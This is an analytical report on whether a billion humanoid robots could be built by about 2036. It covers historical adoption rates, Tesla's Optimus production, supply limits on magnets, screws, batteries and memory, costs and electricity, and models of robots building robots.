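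Smartphones also had advantages that humanoids lack. They cost a few hundred dollars, whereas the more capable full-size humanoids average about $53,000. A phone has almost no moving parts, while a humanoid has dozens of joints that carry loads and wear down. Most importantly, most smartphone buyers were replacing an ordinary mobile phone, and humanoids have no such predecessor. Makers were already shipping about a billion ordinary phones a year in 2007, so the factories, shops and customers were in place.

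Tablet computer shipments grew faster than humanoid shipments would need to, but they had help from an existing industry. Makers shipped about 1 million tablets in 2009, 17 million in 2010 and 73 million in 2011, and shipments peaked at 227 million in 2014. On average, they doubled in less than eight months over those five years. A tablet was close to a large smartphone, so makers could use existing screens, chips and assembly lines. After the peak, shipments fell by about 30% in two years because owners were in no hurry to replace their tablets.

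An electric car is closer in price to a full-size humanoid, and both depend on motors, batteries, electronics and software. The IEA expects the world's fleet of electric cars to grow more than sixfold between 2025 and 2035, to as many as 510 million, which implies about 80 million in 2025. If that projection is right, electric cars will have taken about 23 years to go from 100,000 to half a billion. They had the advantage of replacing a product that people already bought in huge numbers, and they were often subsidized.

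Electric cars have been successful, but their sales also stopped growing exponentially when electric cars made up about 5% of the cars on the road. Yearly sales have risen by about 3.5 million in each of the past five years, according to the IEA. This is linear growth, so the percentage increase gets smaller every year. In China, sales grew by more than 75% a year from 2020 to 2024 and then by less than 20% in 2025. Outlook Business reported that world sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 8% lower than a year earlier, partly because China had brought back a purchase tax and scaled down its trade-in scheme.

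Petrol cars, which needed a new industry, spread far more slowly. The number registered in the United States rose from about 80,000 in 1905 to 2.3 million in 1915, the decade when Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line. That was a thirtyfold increase, while Musk's prediction requires a 10,000-fold one. Solar panels are a poor match for humanoids in almost every other respect. They are cheap and identical and have no moving parts, which suits them to mass production, yet going from 100,000 panels to a billion still took nearly four decades.

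Household robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, are the only robots that ordinary people have bought in large numbers. Sales of consumer robots rose by 37% in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Even if people had bought as many in each of the past five years as they did in 2025, and all of them still worked, only about 170 million would be in use, more than two decades after the Roomba made robot vacuums popular. These robots are far simpler and cheaper than humanoids, but they do only one or two chores, and a humanoid that could do most housework would appeal to many more people.

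The wartime aircraft industry is the best case for the view that money and urgency can overcome industrial limits. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. A bomber was more complicated and far more expensive than a humanoid, but the government guaranteed the orders and car plants switched to making aircraft and engines. Output more than tripled in the first year and grew 2.5-fold in the second, which is the pace humanoids would need. Growth then slowed to 1.8-fold in the third year and 12% in the fourth. Part of the slowdown came from a shift to heavier aircraft, which took more labour and material, so the number of aircraft understates the industry's growth.

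## Could a billion robots be built and paid for?

Tesla's plan for Optimus comes closest to the scale that Musk's prediction needs. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes two production lines. Tesla designed the first, in Fremont, California, to make 1 million robots a year in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It is designing the second, in Texas, for a long-term capacity of 10 million a year. The Texas line will make Optimus 4, the next version of the robot, according to StatementDog's transcript of Tesla's second-quarter investor call, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

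If the number of humanoids grows by the same percentage each year and reaches a billion in 2036, makers will have to add about 600 million that year. That would take 600 production lines as large as Tesla's in Fremont, or 60 as large as the one it plans in Texas. At full capacity, those two lines together would supply less than 2% of the robots needed that year.

On the steady path, the world adds 6 million humanoids in 2031 and 15 million in 2032. If both of Tesla's lines were at full speed by 2031, they could supply more than that year's growth. But to stay on the path between 2035 and 2036, companies would need to bring another 36 Texas-sized plants up to full speed in about a year. They would have to commit the money well before they knew whether the robots would sell.

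### How far Tesla has got

Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had begun producing Optimus at Fremont. Its quarterly update called the operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no annual capacity or production rate, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Tesla also cautioned that the robot's design and manufacturing process could still change.

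Musk told investors the same day that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the Fremont line, and that reaching the full rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). He expects to deliver the first robots to outside customers around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027, according to a Chinese account of the call (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

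He sounded more confident at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, where he predicted a very useful robot "made at scale in roughly Q4 of next year", according to *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, a CNN article published by KSL. The two statements are compatible if production rises sharply only in the last months of 2027. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026), in *特斯拉股东会实录*, noted that he did not say Tesla would deliver the line's full capacity of a million robots that year.

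The most specific figures for current output come from The Information, a technology news site, as cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). The site reported that Tesla's output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and that managers wanted a line that could build more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. That would still be only a twentieth of the full rate if the line built 1,000 a week. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed both Optimus sites as under construction, so the August robots presumably came from a pilot line or finished parts of the new one.

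Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing, training and data collection. If "several hundred" means 300 a week, Tesla would build about 6,000 between August and the end of December. Nearly all of them would not appear in sales counts, but they would raise the estimate of 80,000 humanoids in use by less than 10%.

### The parts

A company that designs a new car can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreen glass from firms that already make them. But Musk told investors that "With Optimus, there is no supply chain", according to the transcript on AllMind. Tesla has had to create suppliers for the new parts or make them itself. Musk puts the number of parts at about 10,000, 易 reported, and the scarcest one limits how fast the whole line can run. The Information found that some suppliers could not maintain quality at high volume.

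Many of the difficult parts move the joints. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian, told CNN that every degree of freedom (an independent direction in which a joint can move) needs its own motor, gearbox and electronics. He also chairs a company developing legless factory robots, so he has a commercial reason to stress the point. The 2022 Optimus prototype had 28 actuators, not counting its hands. Outside breakdowns of the design usually divide these into 14 rotary actuators, which turn a joint through a gearbox, and 14 linear ones, which turn a screw to push or pull a limb. The hand that Tesla showed in 2024 has 22 degrees of freedom, so a pair of hands can have more moving joints than the rest of the robot.

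A humanoid also needs a battery, cameras, sensors that measure force in the joints and fingertips, and a computer to run the AI model.

At 70 kilograms each, 600 million humanoids would weigh 42 million tonnes, about a third as much as the new cars the world buys every year. Steel, aluminium and plastic therefore won't stop anyone from building a billion robots. The table below covers four items that might limit production.

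| Item | Per robot | For a billion | For 600 million in 2036 | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | 3 kg | 3 million tonnes | 1.8 million tonnes | roughly 270,000 tonnes a year |
| Precision screws | 14 | 14 billion | 8.4 billion | no reliable public total |
| Batteries | 2.3 kWh | 2.3 TWh | 1.4 TWh | capacity of about 3 TWh a year in 2024 |
| Working memory (DRAM) | 64 GB | 64 billion GB | 38 billion GB | roughly 40 billion GB a year |

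The table uses round numbers for a full-size robot. The magnet figure is the middle of the usual estimates of 2 to 4 kilograms, and the battery is the one in Tesla's 2022 prototype. Nvidia sells robot computers with 64 or 128 gigabytes of memory, and the table uses the lower amount. A small humanoid, such as Unitree's R1 at about 25 kilograms, needs much less of almost everything. A billion robots of that size would be far easier to build, but they could not do much heavy work.

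### Magnets and screws

The robots' motors use magnets that contain iron, boron and neodymium, a rare-earth metal. These are the strongest magnets made in bulk, and they allow a motor small enough to fit inside a knee or wrist to lift a useful load. A billion humanoids would need about eleven years of the world's current output of these magnets.

Most of the increase in demand for magnets would come in the last two years. On the steady path, humanoids need about 290,000 tonnes of magnets in 2034, 720,000 in 2035 and 1.8 million in 2036. The increase in the last year alone is four times what the whole world makes now. If the growth were spread evenly over ten years, it would be manageable, because magnet makers would have to expand by about 23% a year to supply 600 million robots in 2036 as well as their existing customers. Known reserves of rare earths are many times larger than the robots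 would require, but mines and refineries are slow to build, and a new mine often takes a decade or more to open. Companies would have to start digging in the next few years, even though nobody has ordered the robots yet.

China makes more than 90% of these magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for magnets containing certain heavy rare earths, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Musk told investors that month that the restriction had affected Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. Such controls could severely limit an American robot maker's output without reducing the world total by much, because Chinese companies already build nearly all humanoids and can buy magnets at home without an export licence.

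Engineers can also avoid the problem by using motors with weaker magnets or none. These are common in industry, but they are heavier for the same force. A robot has to lift its own arms, so extra weight in the wrist requires a bigger motor in the elbow and an even bigger one in the shoulder.

Precision screws worry robot makers for a different reason. Heavily loaded joints are best served by the planetary roller screw, a threaded shaft surrounded by small threaded rollers. The rollers share the load, so a slim screw can support a robot's weight at the knee. Screw manufacturers have to grind every thread to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, which is slow and requires expensive machines. Until recently, their main customers were in fields such as aerospace and machine tools, which need relatively few screws.

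If a grinding machine finished one screw every ten minutes (a rate invented for this example) and never stopped, it would make about 53,000 screws a year, and 8.4 billion screws would take 160,000 machines. 财联社 reported that Musk told shareholders in December that some of Tesla's new gear-making methods were more than ten times as productive as existing ones, while keeping to micrometre precision. A similar gain for screws would cut the number of machines to 16,000, a large but no longer absurd amount of specialised equipment.

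Gearbox production would need a similar increase. The world installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, and at six joints each they needed a little over 3 million precision gearboxes. Six hundred million humanoids with 14 each would need more than 2,500 times as many. Some humanoid makers already accept less precise movement in order to use simpler types of gearbox, which other industries make in much larger quantities. Manufacturers seem more likely to reach a billion robots with these cheaper designs than by expanding today's precision gearbox industry 2,500-fold.

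### Batteries and chips

Batteries are the easiest of the four. New humanoids would need 1.4 terawatt-hours of them in 2036. The world's battery factories could already make more than twice that much in 2024, according to the IEA, and they are expanding to supply electric cars and power grids. Tesla lists about 47 gigawatt-hours of annual capacity for its own battery cells, including a plant still starting up. That would supply 20 million robots a year if Tesla stopped putting the cells in cars.

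Robots that moved day and night would need more replacement batteries. At the 500 watts that Tesla gave for brisk walking, a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery lasts about four and a half hours, so each robot would use about five full charges a day, or about 1,900 a year. That is enough to wear out many lithium batteries within a year or two. A billion such robots could need between 1 and 2 terawatt-hours of replacement batteries a year, as much as all the new robots built in the final year would need.

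Memory chips look much harder to supply. At 64 gigabytes each, the robots added in 2036 would take nearly all of the world's current output of DRAM, the fast working memory in computers and phones. Memory has been scarce throughout 2026 because AI data centres are buying so much of it, and this has made phones and computers more expensive. Robot makers would be competing for the same chips with companies that can use them profitably right away. A robot could carry less memory by keeping part of its AI model on a distant server, but it would still have to control its balance on board because waiting for the server's reply would take too long.

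The main processors are a smaller problem. Tesla plans to put its AI5 chip in Optimus from about April 2027. If a robot's processor measured 400 square millimetres, four times the size of a typical phone processor, 600 million of them would use about twice as much silicon as the processors in a year's smartphones.

Tesla wrote that it expected demand for chips to exceed the industry's existing and planned capacity, and it wants to make both processors and memory itself. It is building a research plant in Austin and has begun early work elsewhere in Texas on a much larger plant called Terafab. Musk told shareholders that Terafab's planned size was about 100 million square feet (9 square kilometres). Tesla has never run a chip factory, and established chipmakers usually need several years to build one and get it working well.

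### The price of a robot

Musk has said that Optimus should cost $20,000 to $25,000 once Tesla makes it in large numbers. He has not always made clear whether he means the cost of production or the price to the customer. If it costs Tesla $20,000 to build, the customer will pay more than that.

No robot as capable as the ones he describes is on sale, and the closest ones cost well above his target price. The more capable full-size humanoids average about $53,000, and UBTECH's brought in more than $100,000 each in 2025. Lighter robots are much cheaper. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a home robot, NEO, at $20,000, and Unitree launched the R1 at $5,900 the same year.

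Estimates of parts costs are more useful than prices, since some companies sell at a loss to win customers. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts of an Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Bank of America estimated that year that the parts of a typical humanoid cost $35,000, and expected the cost to fall to between $13,000 and $17,000 in the first half of the 2030s.

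A fall of that size would be normal for a manufactured product. According to Wright's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of making something drops by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The drop has been around 20% for solar panels and lithium batteries. Even at a cautious 10%, parts that cost $46,000 today would cost $20,000 after eight doublings, when the world had made about 25 million robots, and around $11,000 by the billionth robot. Parts that cost $131,000 today would still cost $32,000 by then, so building a billion robots cheaply probably depends on Chinese parts.

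Wright's law describes how costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, but it doesn't account for shortages. If robot makers wanted almost all of the world's supply of memory and seven times its supply of magnets, the prices of both would rise steeply, at least until new mines and factories opened. Musk's price is therefore believable for tens of millions of robots but less so for 600 million in a single year.

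### The bill

A billion robots at $20,000 each would cost $20 trillion. At today's $53,000 each, they would cost $53 trillion, nearly half of everything the world produces in a year.

Most of the spending would come at the end. At $20,000 a robot, the steady path would cost about $2 trillion in 2034, nearly $5 trillion in 2035 and $12 trillion in 2036. The world spends roughly $3 trillion a year on new cars. It invests about $30 trillion a year in houses, roads, factories, machines and other lasting goods, and the 2036 spending on humanoids would equal 40% of that. The world economy will be larger by 2036, and $12 trillion might then be about 6% of its output. Countries have spent larger shares of their output on wars and building booms, though usually with governments or banks directing the money.

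The spending would not stop at a billion, either. If a robot lasts four years, replacements alone would cost $5 trillion a year.

Companies would also have to build factories before they could sell any robots. Tesla has not published the cost of the Fremont line. If each million robots of annual capacity took $5 billion, including the suppliers' plants (a guess to illustrate the scale), capacity for 600 million would take $3 trillion. That is 150 times what Tesla expects to invest in its whole business in 2026. Tesla lowered that figure in October from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion and did not say which projects would get less, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*. Tesla's operating profit for the third quarter was $718 million, 56% lower than a year earlier, according to 易. One company's profits can't finance an expansion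 this large, so the money would have to come from investors who expected an enormous market.

### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Buyers would pay for the robots if they could recover the money quickly. The table shows how long that would take for an employer, assuming that repairs, electricity and supervision cost 15% of the purchase price each year. The higher labour cost, $50,000 a year, is roughly that of a warehouse worker in the United States, and the lower one, $10,000, is roughly that of a factory worker in a middle-income country.

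| Price of robot | Work done, compared with one person | Payback where a worker costs $50,000 | Payback where a worker costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | half | 11 months | 10 years |
| $20,000 | the same | 5 months | 2.9 years |
| $20,000 | five times | 1 month | 5 months |
| $53,000 | half | 3.1 years | never |
| $53,000 | the same | 15 months | 26 years |
| $53,000 | five times | 3 months | 15 months |

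If the robots work, employers in rich countries will have a very strong case for buying them. At today's price, even a humanoid half as productive as a person would just about pay for itself within a four-year life. Few American employers would turn down a $20,000 robot that matched a human worker, and orders would reach a scale that now seems implausible.

However, rich countries could not absorb a billion such robots by replacing workers. They have only about 600 million workers, many of whom do office work that software will take over first. Most of the world's manual workers earn far less than workers in rich countries, so replacing them would be less profitable. A $20,000 robot that did the work of a person earning $10,000 a year would make its owner a profit of $8,000 over four years, which is a small return given the risk that it breaks in the third year. Reaching Musk's billion would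 therefore require robots that do much more than one person's work, prices well below $20,000, or a very large number of buyers who are not employers.

Households are the obvious buyers. A $20,000 robot that lasted four years would cost a family about $8,000 a year, or nearly $700 a month, with the same allowance for repairs. Well over a billion cars are in use, and many cost their first owners at least $20,000, so families can afford machines in this price range. But a car often lasts fifteen years and then passes to several more owners in poorer countries. Longer-lived robots and a market in used ones would raise demand almost as much as a lower price would.

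### Electricity

Tesla said in 2022 that its prototype drew about 100 watts while sitting and 500 watts while walking briskly. A robot that worked eight hours a day at 500 watts and sat for the other sixteen would use 5.6 kilowatt-hours a day, about a fifth of what an average American home uses. A billion of them would use about 2,000 terawatt-hours a year, or between 6% and 7% of the roughly 31,000 that the world generated in 2024. If they all walked briskly 24 hours a day, they would use about 4,400 terawatt-hours, or 14%. Charging losses would add a little to both totals, and the data centres that train and assist the robots could add much more.

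Running the eight-hour robot would cost its owner only around $300 a year. The world could also generate enough power without much trouble if it had a decade to prepare, since generation rose by about 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2024 alone. The difficulty is again the timing, because on the steady path the robots added in 2036 alone would need about as much extra electricity as the whole world added in 2024, while demand from data centres, cars and heating would also be rising.

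Musk has warned that AI chips will be 15 gigawatts short of electricity in 2027. A billion robots on the eight-hour schedule would draw an average of 233 gigawatts, more than fifteen times that shortfall. He hopes to supply part of the demand with solar power, and Cailian Press reported that Tesla aims to make 100 gigawatts of solar equipment a year in Texas. Panels average far less than their rated power because of night and cloud, so powering the robots would take about ten years of the Texas output.

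Unlike data centres, though, robots can plug in almost anywhere and charge when power is plentiful. Their demand would also be small for several years. Fifteen gigawatts would run about 64 million robots, and the steady path doesn't reach that number until the end of 2033. Power companies would then have three years to supply nearly sixteen times as much power.

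## Would robots that build robots change the pace?

Musk told the G20 meeting that robots would begin to make other robots, slowly at first and then very quickly. If he is right, the robot industry's workforce would grow along with its output. The products that spread fastest in the past, such as smartphones, did not have this advantage. It is the best reason to think that humanoids could break the historical pattern, provided robots start building robots early enough.

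### A simple model

Suppose that one robot takes *L* hours of human work to make, counting everyone from the miner to the person who tests the finished machine. Each robot does as much work in a year as a person does in *h* hours, and a share *s* of all robots work on making more robots. The number of robots then grows at a yearly rate of

*s* × *h* / *L*

As an example, take *L* = 600, *h* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.1. Six hundred hours is about right for a $30,000 robot if 60% of the price ends up as wages at $30 an hour. It is probably optimistic, because Chinese wages are much lower and the same money pays for more hours there. The 10,000 hours come from Musk's claim that a robot will produce as much as five people, each working 2,000 hours a year. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the robot would have to work faster than a person as well as longer.

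The growth rate is then 0.1 × 10,000 / 600, or 1.67 a year. Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by 1.67 gives a doubling time of 0.42 years, or five months. Musk's prediction requires a doubling every nine months, so robots like these could meet it easily. The table shows results for other assumptions, all invented for illustration.

| Work done by each robot | *L* | *h* | *s* | Doubling time | If robots last four years |
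|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people's | 600 | 10,000 | 10% | 5 months | 6 months |
| One person's | 600 | 2,000 | 10% | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| One person's | 600 | 2,000 | 50% | 5 months | 6 months |
| Half a person's | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 14 years | the number shrinks |

In the last row, a robot does the equivalent of 400 hours of work making robots over its life, but replacing it takes 2,000, so people would have to do most of the work to keep the number of robots steady. Manufacturers can reduce *L* with ordinary automation, and owners can choose a high *s* for a few years, but *h* depends on what the robots can do.

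### Machines and delays

The model treats labour as the only limit on production. But robots need grinding machines to make precision screws, so doubling the number of robots without adding grinding machines would hardly increase the output of screws. The same is true of mines, chip plants and power stations.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. Permits add to this time, and having more robots would not speed up their approval.

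If a robot's work goes into a factory that has not opened yet, it adds to the number of robots only after a delay. For the robots in the table's first row, a six-month delay would lengthen the doubling time from five months to eight, a one-year delay to eleven, and a two-year delay to fifteen. So with a one-year delay, even robots with five times a person's output would miss Musk's date.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work, their owners reinvested everything, and production methods stayed as they were in 2017. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) combines US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others with data on the equipment each one holds and how quickly it wears out. On these assumptions, the economy could double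 about every 15 months at factories' present working hours, or every 10 or 11 months if they ran at emergency intensity.

If the robots and computers cost nothing, the doubling time would fall only from 15 months to about 14. Once robots can do the work, growth is limited by buildings and machinery, so a whole economy can't achieve the five-month doubling in the simple model. A small robot industry could grow faster for a while by buying steel, electricity and machine tools from the rest of the economy. But by 2036 the steady path requires spending on humanoids equal to 40% of today's world investment, and an industry that size can't rely on other industries' spare capacity.

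Parts of Binder's result are less secure than he suggests. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) wrote that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but his own technical work shows the doubling time rising from 15 months to just over two years. A reader also objected that it might be impossible to double the most advanced chip plants every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but said he had not looked into them in detail. This is a serious gap because memory is already scarce in 2026.

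### Why robots would help little at first

If there are 100,000 humanoids at the end of 2026, and each does the work of five people in a factory, they will equal 500,000 workers, or about 0.1% of the nearly half a billion people who work in manufacturing. The real contribution is far smaller, since customers had bought only about 1,900 humanoids for production work by the middle of 2026. People will therefore have to build the early generations of robots.

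They can also do it without much help. The table shows how many full-time workers the steady path to a billion robots would need if each took 600 hours to make.

| Year | Robots added | Full-time workers needed | Compared with today's manufacturing workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 150,000 | 45,000 | 0.01% |
| 2030 | 2.4 million | 720,000 | 0.1% |
| 2033 | 38 million | 11 million | 2% |
| 2035 | 240 million | 72 million | 14% |
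| 2036 | 602 million | 181 million | 36% |

Until about 2033, robot makers would not be seriously short of workers. Replacing their staff with humanoids might save money, but it would not make the industry grow much faster. In the last two years of the forecast, however, robots would have to do much of the work, or manufacturers would need to drastically cut the labor hours needed to build each robot, because no industry could hire and train another 100 million people in twelve months.

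Labour also seems unlikely to limit production early on, judging by Denain and Rivière's staffing figures. They estimate that plants producing 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, which works out at 8 to 24 hours of work per robot. Most of the labour is in the supply chain, and they found that a shortage of precision gearboxes would limit production sooner than a shortage of workers.

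Denain and Rivière left recursive production out of their forecast because they expect it to begin only after many capable robots are already at work. Even without it, they think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, factories run by people could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The steady path requires 2.4 million in 2030 and 6 million in 2031. Their estimate therefore implies that production could keep up with Musk's prediction for the next four or five years without recursive production, as long as people want to buy the robots.

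When robots would do a large share of factory work depends mainly on how productive they are. Suppose that half of all humanoids work in factories and the number of human workers stays the same. If each robot does five people's work, humanoids on the steady path would do a tenth of all factory work by late 2032 and half by spring 2035. If each does one person's work, they would reach a tenth in the summer of 2034 and half only at the end of 2036, by which time a billion humanoids are supposed to exist.

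### What robots do in robot factories now

UBTECH opened a factory for humanoid robots in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), two of the company's own models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, work there alongside human staff, stacking, unstacking, loading and carrying goods. People and the factory's fixed robot arms presumably still do the delicate assembly work.

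The line finishes a robot every ten minutes and has a planned capacity of just over 10,000 a year. At that speed, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, less than a year of single shifts. If UBTECH had the parts and the orders, it could therefore increase output severalfold by running the line day and night with human workers. Its sales of full-size humanoids are still far below the planned capacity.

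*China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* (Richman, 2026) reported that the Chinese carmaker XPeng called the production system for its Iron robot 80% autonomous and said that Iron robots were already helping to build others. Conventional automation could account for almost all of that 80%, and XPeng had not yet begun mass production.

American companies have similar plans. Figure wrote in *BotQ*, a description of its factory, that its humanoids would assemble important components and carry goods between stations. Jabil, a contract manufacturer that builds Apptronik's Apollo robot, planned to start Apollo on simple, repetitive jobs in its plants.

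The Japanese company Fanuc has used robot arms to help make robot arms since the 1980s, yet Denain and Rivière found that world production of arms doubles only about every eight years. Using robots in place of some workers can make robots cheaper and more plentiful, but the industry still grows only as fast as people find uses for its products.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* checks whether production is starting to run without people. It follows each dollar spent on a product down the whole supply chain and calculates the share that ends up paying for capital, such as machines and buildings, rather than labour. If the share reached 100%, machines would be reproducing themselves with no human work. In July 2026 the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly. Too few capable humanoids exist to affect it yet, but it should rise well before the last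 two years of growth in Musk's prediction.

### When could rapid growth begin?

Most researchers who expect an automated industry to grow explosively estimate that it would double about once a year at first. They disagree more about what would start it.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates how many robots could be made by converting existing car factories. He assumes that robots have become good enough to replace people in many physical jobs, so demand is almost unlimited. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a total weight of 135 million tonnes. If half that industrial capacity went into 80-kilogram robots, it would produce roughly a billion a year, and Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years.

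Weight is a poor guide here, because presses that stamp car doors can't make gearboxes for robot wrists. A reader with an interest in manufacturing similarly told Todd that the flow of parts usually limits a factory, and that precise machines with many joints are still largely made by hand. He expected the change to take 20 years. Without converted car plants, Todd estimated 17 years of annual doubling, starting from 10,000 robots a year. Starting from the 50,000 or more that makers will ship in 2026, it would take a little over 14. Todd thinks superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than historical experience suggests, though he calls this a guess. A reply to *How quickly could robots scale up* on LessWrong went further, predicting a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence.

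Superintelligence also drives the growth in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and other forecasters. By 2028, AI systems far more intelligent than any human run special economic zones where governments have waived most rules. The AI directs human workers through phones and smart glasses as they convert factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, but trade with the outside world makes it grow faster.

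A million robots a month is 12 million a year, while the steady path to Musk's billion adds only 380,000 in 2028. One of the scenario's supporting arguments is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory mostly assembles parts made elsewhere, so a fair comparison would include the weight of all its suppliers' plants. The scenario also depends on superintelligence arriving almost immediately. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a newer scenario from the same team, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless governments intervened. The new scenario is a recommendation in which they do intervene, though *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes growth as roughly a doubling every year even then.

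The research organisation Forethought calls this kind of growth an "industrial explosion". In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without them, and eventually machines build things atom by atom. They discuss doubling times as short as a week, presumably for the third phase, whose machines nobody knows how to build. According to Binder, Davidson and Rose Hadshar earlier estimated a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy using more familiar technology, which is close to his own estimate.

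In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), Binder also models the initial period, when the economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too few machine tools. The timeline starts when robots and AI can do all human work. With factories at emergency intensity, the United States would have about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, and the number would then double about once a year. Electricity is the slowest important industry to expand. With half a year's construction delay and half of output reinvested, it would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

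This gives a rough deadline for full automation if Musk's prediction is to come true. Suppose "hundreds of millions" means 300 million, and the rest of the world, whose economy is about three times as large as America's, keeps pace. The world would then pass a billion robots just under eight years after full automation. For that to happen by September 2036, full automation would have to arrive around the end of 2028, or earlier if construction is delayed. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current AI was not close to that level, and that nobody knew whether it would arrive in 2030 or 2050.

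Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. That holds only if they can learn the remaining task, which may be the hardest one. He also thinks regulation would only delay the growth, because a country that allowed robots would become so much richer than its neighbours. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is, which seems right. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

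Musk predicted humanoids, but most of this research is about robots of any kind. Binder expects the automated workforce to consist of robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on wheeled bases. He used humanoids in his cost estimates as a cautious assumption, since more specialised machines would probably be cheaper. So recursive production could succeed completely and still leave the world with well under a billion humanoids.

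### Would robots outnumber people?

Musk's later figures, 10 billion humanoids in 2041 and 100 billion in 2046, imply a doubling every eighteen months after the first billion. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the human population at about 9.2 billion in 2041 and 9.5 billion in 2046. On these figures, humanoids would begin to outnumber people in the middle of 2041, and five years later there would be more than ten for every person.

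Robots that build robots make Musk's larger totals easier to believe than the first billion, because each later date allows more time for the technology to appear. Assuming the number of robots doubles every year once industry is fully automated, the same rough calculation gives 10 billion by 2041 if full automation arrives in 2030, and 100 billion by 2046 if it arrives in 2032.

Physical limits would still matter. Makers would have to add about 3.7 billion humanoids in the year before the total reached 10 billion, roughly three times today's annual smartphone sales. Ten billion robots working eight hours a day would use two thirds of the electricity the world generated in 2024, and 100 billion would use more than six times that year's total. Binder found that if growth were powered by clean electricity at today's costs, output would double about every two years, which is slower than Musk's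 totals require.

It is also unclear who would want so many robots. In 2025, Musk guessed that everyone would want one or two, and that there would eventually be three to five per person, or 20 to 30 billion, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk on Optimus robots*. Five per person would be about 41 billion at today's population. eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla’s Robots, Calls AI ‘Supersonic Tsunami’* reported his estimate of a market for 20 billion.

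Most families would probably share a robot, as they do a washing machine. The world has roughly 2.3 billion households, so two humanoids in every home, including the poorest, would come to fewer than 5 billion. Workplaces would have to take the rest of the ten billion. If each robot did the work of five people, about 700 million could do everything that the world's 3.6 billion workers do now, so ten billion would need a great deal of new work. Todd suggests that several robots per person might work mainly in mining, construction and factories.

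A hundred billion robots makes sense only if a few people control enormous numbers of them, as Musk suggested in the interview with 央视财经. A hundred million people with a thousand robots each would account for the total. Musk said in 2023, according to Fortune, that it was not even clear what an economy would mean once robots outnumbered people.

One reader of Binder's work asked who would buy all the goods from an economy that kept doubling. Another replied that rival powers could keep building weapons and factories without limit. Either task would keep a hundred billion robots busy, but neither gives much reason to make them humanoid.

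## Can humanoid robots do useful work yet?

Humanoid robots can now do a few simple factory jobs without a person guiding their movements, such as sorting metal brackets into boxes or loading sheet-metal parts for a welding machine. They are usually slower than people, and someone has to deal with their mistakes. They would need to do far more than this before people would buy hundreds of millions of them, and more still before they could run the factories that make them.

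### How a humanoid turns an instruction into movement

When told to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid has to work out the steps, choose its movements and stay on its feet. Engineers usually divide this work between AI models that run at different speeds.

Google DeepMind demonstrated this task in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how a planning model breaks the job into steps and tracks whether each one has worked. A vision-language-action model then turns camera images and the instruction for each step into movements of the arms, hands and legs.

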